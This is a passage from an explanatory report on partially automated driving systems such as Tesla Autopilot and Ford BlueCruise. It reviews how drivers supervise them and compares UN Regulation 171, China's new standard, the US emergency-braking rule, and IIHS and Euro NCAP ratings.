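Drivers also seem to respond when the car brakes too late. Wang and Zhou modeled how people brake after taking over, and used the model to estimate how a person would have driven in the seconds before the takeover. They compared the car with the model using the ratio of closing speed to gap. For every 0.01 per second by which the car's ratio exceeded the model's, the odds of the system switching off in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. The effect is fairly small, and accounting for it improved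 predictions only slightly.

But the dataset includes only takeovers, just as crash files include only crashes. It contains no drives in which the car made a mistake and the driver did nothing, so it can't show what share of mistakes drivers catch. It's also unclear how many of the takeovers prevented a crash, since the car might have braked a moment later. Some interventions also cause crashes, including the 111 in NHTSA's Autopilot files in which drivers accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

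Counting catches as a benefit has a more basic problem. If lane centering heads for a barrier and the driver pulls the car back, the driver has prevented a crash that would probably not have threatened someone driving by hand. Even many such rescues would show only that people can supervise, not that they are safer with the system on. To make them safer, the automation also has to prevent mistakes that people would have made themselves. There is some evidence that it does. In a field study of Cadillacs that Cicchino cites, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in hand driving under similar conditions.

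To measure supervision directly, researchers would need video of takeovers and of a random sample of drives without takeovers. Reviewers could then look for mistakes by the car that the driver missed but that happened not to cause a crash. Researchers could replay the takeovers in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done by itself. The records would also have to include light, weather and the state of the lane markings, with the miles driven under each condition.

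The cleanest test of overall safety would make the system available to the same drivers in some randomly chosen months and not in others. At the rate of airbag crashes in Teslas driven by hand on highways, the trial would need about 1.7 billion miles with the system available and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in those crashes. Few organisations other than a large carmaker could run a trial of that size, but Teslas covered 1.2 billion highway miles with FSD in ten months of 2025. A smaller trial would be enough if it measured near misses instead, provided that near misses predict crashes equally well whether or not the system is available.

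Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had watched the company's clips of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Two large screens in Tesla's Utah office displayed the number of miles between interventions, which one former employee said went up and down.

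## Rules and ratings meant to keep the driver attentive

No regulator has run a trial on that scale, but the UN and China have written rules for partial automation (Level 2). Two organisations that rate cars for buyers also test how well these systems keep drivers attentive. The United States has no performance standard for Level 2 systems. It has one for automatic emergency braking, but carmakers may get until 2031 to meet it.

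### Alerts under UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 came into force on 22 September 2024. It applies in countries that have adopted it, including those of the European Union, where an authority has to approve a new type of car before the maker can sell it. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the car must monitor both the driver's eyes and the driver's hands. Above 10 km/h (6 mph), it has to act within these times:

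| Step | After the driver looks away | After the driver lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 to 20 s |
| Order to take over at once | 13 s | Not required |
| Start of an automatic stop | 18 s | 25 to 30 s |

At a steady 70 mph, a car whose driver looks away covers 563 metres before it has to start stopping.

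These limits alone would have changed little in San Antonio, because Ford's system already met the five-second limit and the regulation counts even a 0.2-second look at the road as renewed attention.

The more useful rule requires carmakers to have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods. The regulation suggests requiring a longer look at the road or alerting the driver immediately, but it sets no numbers.

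Under a much stricter rule, a car would cancel an alert only after the driver had watched the road for two full seconds. The San Antonio driver got an alert eight seconds before the crash, and no record shows where he looked for the next three seconds. If he watched the road for less than two of them, the alert would have grown stronger about five seconds before impact, when he could still have stopped. If he watched for two seconds and then looked back at the screen, the next alert would have come at most one second before impact. Even this rule might not have saved the Honda driver.

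The required lockout after misuse is mild. If the car has begun an automatic stop more than once, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car. A driver who always responds just before the automatic stop is never locked out. By comparison, Tesla's US recall update can suspend Autopilot for a week.

The regulation's drafters acknowledge that monitoring cannot directly tell whether a driver's mind is on the road.

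### Hands-free driving and Tesla's European application

The original regulation left its hands-free rules blank. According to the United Nations (2025), amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 added them. The amendments allow carmakers to omit requests for the driver to hold the wheel and allow the system to start manoeuvres by itself, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules.

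A second set of rules followed in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). A car may now overtake without asking the driver to confirm, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere.

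ETSC objects that drivers pay less attention as the car does more, while remaining legally responsible for everything it does. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records a similar concern from Norway's delegate, who welcomed improvements to driver monitoring but thought the hands-free extensions might bring these systems too close to full automated driving.

Dropping the hands check removes a second check that can catch what the camera misses. In Philadelphia, the camera classified the driver as looking at the road when she was probably looking at a phone. A request to hold the wheel might have interrupted her, although she could have kept the phone in her other hand. The hands check also has limits, since the Autopilot drivers at emergency scenes had their hands on the wheel and still did not react.

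Regulators have also discussed extending hands-free driving beyond motorways. An April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would allow it at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) on "highway-like" roads. A later draft defined these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between opposing traffic, and no level crossings or intersections (GlobalAutoRegs).

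Carmakers can also seek an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets a national authority provisionally approve new technology that existing rules do not allow if the maker shows that it is at least as safe. Other EU countries can accept that approval while the European Commission decides whether to extend it to the whole EU. Tesla prepared its *Article 39* crash figures for such an application. The mileage Tesla has reported in Europe suggests that drivers there already use FSD.

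The names of these systems are another problem. Regulation 171 forbids carmakers from misleading customers about a system's level of automation, and ETSC wants a new EU agency to stop them from using terms like "Full Self-Driving" for systems that need a driver.

### When the car leaves its operating conditions

The UN regulation uses "shall aim to" instead of "shall" for things that a system may not always manage, such as detecting that the car has left the system's operating conditions. Once the system detects this, it must end its assistance in a controllable way and tell the driver immediately. If it detects that the car is approaching the limit of those conditions, it must warn the driver "with appropriate lead time".

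If a system cannot detect one of its own limits, the maker can still get approval by persuading the authority that this does not make the system unsafe. A car that cannot detect glare from low sun could therefore comply. The rule on faults is stricter and requires a system to be able to detect a blocked sensor. The text does not specify whether glare counts as a blocked sensor or as a difficult condition, which could determine whether the system must detect it.

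The rules on speed are firmer:

- The system cannot assist above the highest speed limit in the country.
- The driver cannot set a standing margin above the limit, as Ford's optional cruise control mode allowed.
- When the car detects a lower limit, it has to reduce its maximum speed automatically, though the maker may let the driver reject the change.

In Philadelphia, these rules would have slowed the Ford from 72 to 45 mph if it had read the work-zone signs and the driver had not overridden it. The car must also have emergency braking, which the driver-assistance system must not suppress.

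### How authorities test a system

The carmaker declares the highest speed at which its system can avoid a stationary vehicle without the driver's help, and the authority checks that claim on a track. The declaration form sets no minimum speed.

The car has to succeed in two runs, and if one of the first two fails, the authority repeats it once. A system that succeeds in a share p of runs therefore passes with a probability of

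p² + 2p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

On the track test alone, a car that avoids the obstacle in 90% of runs has a 97% chance of passing, and one that avoids it in only 70% of runs still has a 78% chance. The maker must also supply evidence that the system succeeds at least 90% of the time, and the authority can ask for more runs.

One test resembles the Philadelphia crash. A car travelling at 50 km/h swerves around a stationary vehicle three seconds before reaching it, and the test car follows at 70 km/h (43 mph). The Ford in Philadelphia was doing 117 km/h, and at that speed a car has 2.8 times as much kinetic energy as at 70 km/h. The regulation also requires authorities to test other speeds but does not specify them.

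The regulation covers darkness less thoroughly than speed. It mentions night as a possible variation in a test with a pedestrian at an intersection, but not in the tests with stationary vehicles. Test drives on public roads must cover different times of day and light levels within the system's declared limits. The manufacturer declares whether the system cannot respond to long-term roadworks, responds when it detects them, or gives an early warning. None of the listed track tests includes a lane diversion like the one Luo met in Anhui.

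### China's standard

China's mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Li (2026), in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, reports that the industry ministry announced it on 2 July. Work on the standard began in 2024, before the Anhui crash, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

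The standard has separate requirements for systems that keep to one lane, change lanes, or follow a navigation route, like the one Luo was using. It also covers how the car communicates with the driver, data recording, the maker's safety guarantees, user instructions and user training (Caixin, *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving*, 2026). The April draft kept the driver responsible while the system is on (Internet Info Agency, *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released, Clarifying Driver Responsibility*, 2026).

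User training is a promising addition because many Chinese consumers say they have had none. UN Regulation 171 requires carmakers to provide free explanations, but its drafters concede they cannot guarantee that drivers will read or understand them. Training also has limits, since Huang knew exactly where his Tesla failed. At a night-time diversion, how far away the car detects an unlit barrier probably matters more than training.

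### The US emergency-braking standard

Because the United States has no standard for Level 2 systems, federal rules do not set alert times, require a lockout or limit hands-free use. NTSB (2026) asked for performance standards in March. For now, NHTSA relies mostly on investigations and recalls, which begin only after a system is on the road.

Emergency braking is different. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will require it on all new cars and light trucks. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, give the main requirements:

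| | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes must act at speeds up to | 90 mph | 45 mph |
| Full avoidance | Up to 62 mph | In several test scenarios |

The standard's darkness requirement is for pedestrians, but NTSB still considers that the standard addresses crashes like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia. At 72 to 75 mph, the standard would have required the Fords to brake for the stopped cars, but not to avoid hitting them.

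Most carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small manufacturers have a year longer. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years. The original dates stand until the agency has taken public comments and made a final decision, so the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading.

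NHTSA's reason is that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, emergency braking had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. This is some of the best evidence that other manufacturers' cars share the Fords' weakness, although the announcement gives no failure rates. It also weakens the case for letting drivers rely on emergency braking as a backup at night.

It is less clear whether this justifies a delay. Cars that fail in 2025 might pass by 2029, and a standard that every car already met would achieve little. NHTSA originally estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, or about 720 over two years. But the benefit would build up slowly as new cars replaced old ones, and carmakers may improve their systems anyway. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a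 campaign group, called the move "an unnecessary delay".

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected one pedestrian test but refused the group's other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The group's president predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make cars more expensive. The group sued in January 2025, and the court has kept the case on hold since February.

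China's first mandatory emergency-braking standard takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*.

### Ratings from IIHS and Euro NCAP

The NTSB considers the driver-monitoring tests run by IIHS and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) stricter than any US rule. Neither organization can stop a carmaker from selling a car, but a poor rating can embarrass the company.

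IIHS rates the safeguards around partial automation, not how well the car steers. To score well, a car has to monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, and slow down if the driver still does not respond. It should also prevent the system from running when the driver has switched off emergency braking, which BlueCruise did not do. In the first ratings, published in March 2024, IIHS rated none of the 14 systems good, one (from Lexus) acceptable, two marginal, and 11 poor, including BlueCruise and Autopilot.

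Euro NCAP also scores how much the car helps, but it limits the credit a carmaker can get for this. When it introduced the grades in 2020, it calculated the total as

score = min(assistance, driver engagement) + safety backup

where safety backup covers emergency braking and what the car does if the driver stops responding. The Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for driver engagement, so only 36 counted and its overall grade was "moderate". The formula makes sense because better automation can lead drivers to watch less. A carmaker with a low engagement score gains nothing by improving the steering alone.

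### Restricting speed, road and visibility

Alerts try to change the driver's behaviour. A carmaker can also stop the system running where it is likely to fail, so that less depends on the driver's judgement. Each restriction would help with different crashes:

| Restriction | Where it could have helped | Where it would have changed little |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways only | Warrenton, where a lorry turned across the road | San Antonio, Rimrock and the sixteen emergency-scene crashes |
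| No faster than the speed limit | Philadelphia | San Antonio |
| Slower or off at roadworks | Philadelphia and Anhui | Mountain View |
| Off when the cameras cannot see well | Rimrock | San Antonio, on a clear and lit road |
| Slower or off on wet roads | Autopilot's loss-of-traction crashes | San Antonio, on a dry road |

Restricting systems to motorways is the easiest rule to enforce with a map, but it would not have prevented most of the best-documented night crashes. Restrictions at roadworks seem more worthwhile, because driving through two miles of roadworks at 45 mph instead of 72 takes one extra minute.

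A stricter approach would cap the speed according to how far the sensors can detect an obstacle. If the car brakes by itself with deceleration a, the highest speed from which it can stop within a detection distance D is about

v = √(2aD)

The Philadelphia Ford detected the Elantra from 49 feet (15 metres). Even with very hard braking on a dry road, a car can stop within that distance only from about 36 mph or less. A system capped at that speed would be almost useless on a motorway, so carmakers rely on the driver to notice hazards that the system would detect too late. One late detection is not enough to set a cap for every car, but the calculation shows how much the design depends on the driver's supervision.

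A rule restricting use in poor visibility works only if the system can reliably detect when visibility has degraded, and NHTSA suspects that FSD can't. Such a rule can also create a danger if the system hands control back to the driver in a fog bank. Regulation 171 addresses part of this problem by requiring that the driver be able to control the car when the system switches off, and by requiring measures against rapid switching on and off. Banning the system at night would be much simpler, since any car can detect darkness, but it would also prevent use on dry, well-marked roads, where cameras often detect lines better at night than by day.

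Carmakers object that strict systems annoy drivers, who then turn them off. If a share o of drivers switches off a safety function that prevents a share e of crashes when it is on, the overall reduction is

(1 − o) × e

As a hypothetical example, if a sensitive function prevents 30% of crashes when it is on, but 40% of owners switch it off, it prevents 18% of crashes overall. A gentler function that prevents 20% when it is on, and that only 5% of owners switch off, prevents 19% overall.

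That is a serious objection to badly tuned emergency braking, because good evidence shows that emergency braking reduces crashes. It is a much weaker objection to strict monitoring of partial automation. A driver who turns off lane centering because of the alerts goes back to steering by hand, usually with emergency braking still on. This reduces safety only if lane centering had a safety benefit, and Cicchino found no convincing evidence of one. Drivers do lose comfort, and tired drivers may lose some safety, but carmakers who cite lost safety benefits should first show how large they are.

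### Little evidence of fewer crashes

Alerts change drivers' behavior in the short term, but the IIHS study of Tesla drivers and Victor and colleagues' track test suggest that drivers can obey alerts without supervising the car well.

Regulation 171 could eventually provide better evidence. Each year, carmakers must report the distance driven with the system on, the serious crashes they know of and the number of automatic stops for unresponsive drivers. Authorities could use these reports to compare crash rates before and after hands-free driving arrived. The comparison would miss some crashes, because carmakers must report a serious crash only if the system was on in the five seconds before it. The reports go to the approval authority, and nobody has to publish them. ETSC says that Europe is "driving blind" without a central agency to collect crash data.

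In January 2026, China's delegate asked the UN working party whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before extending them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the head of the drafting group answered that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any country, and the delegates then adopted the draft.
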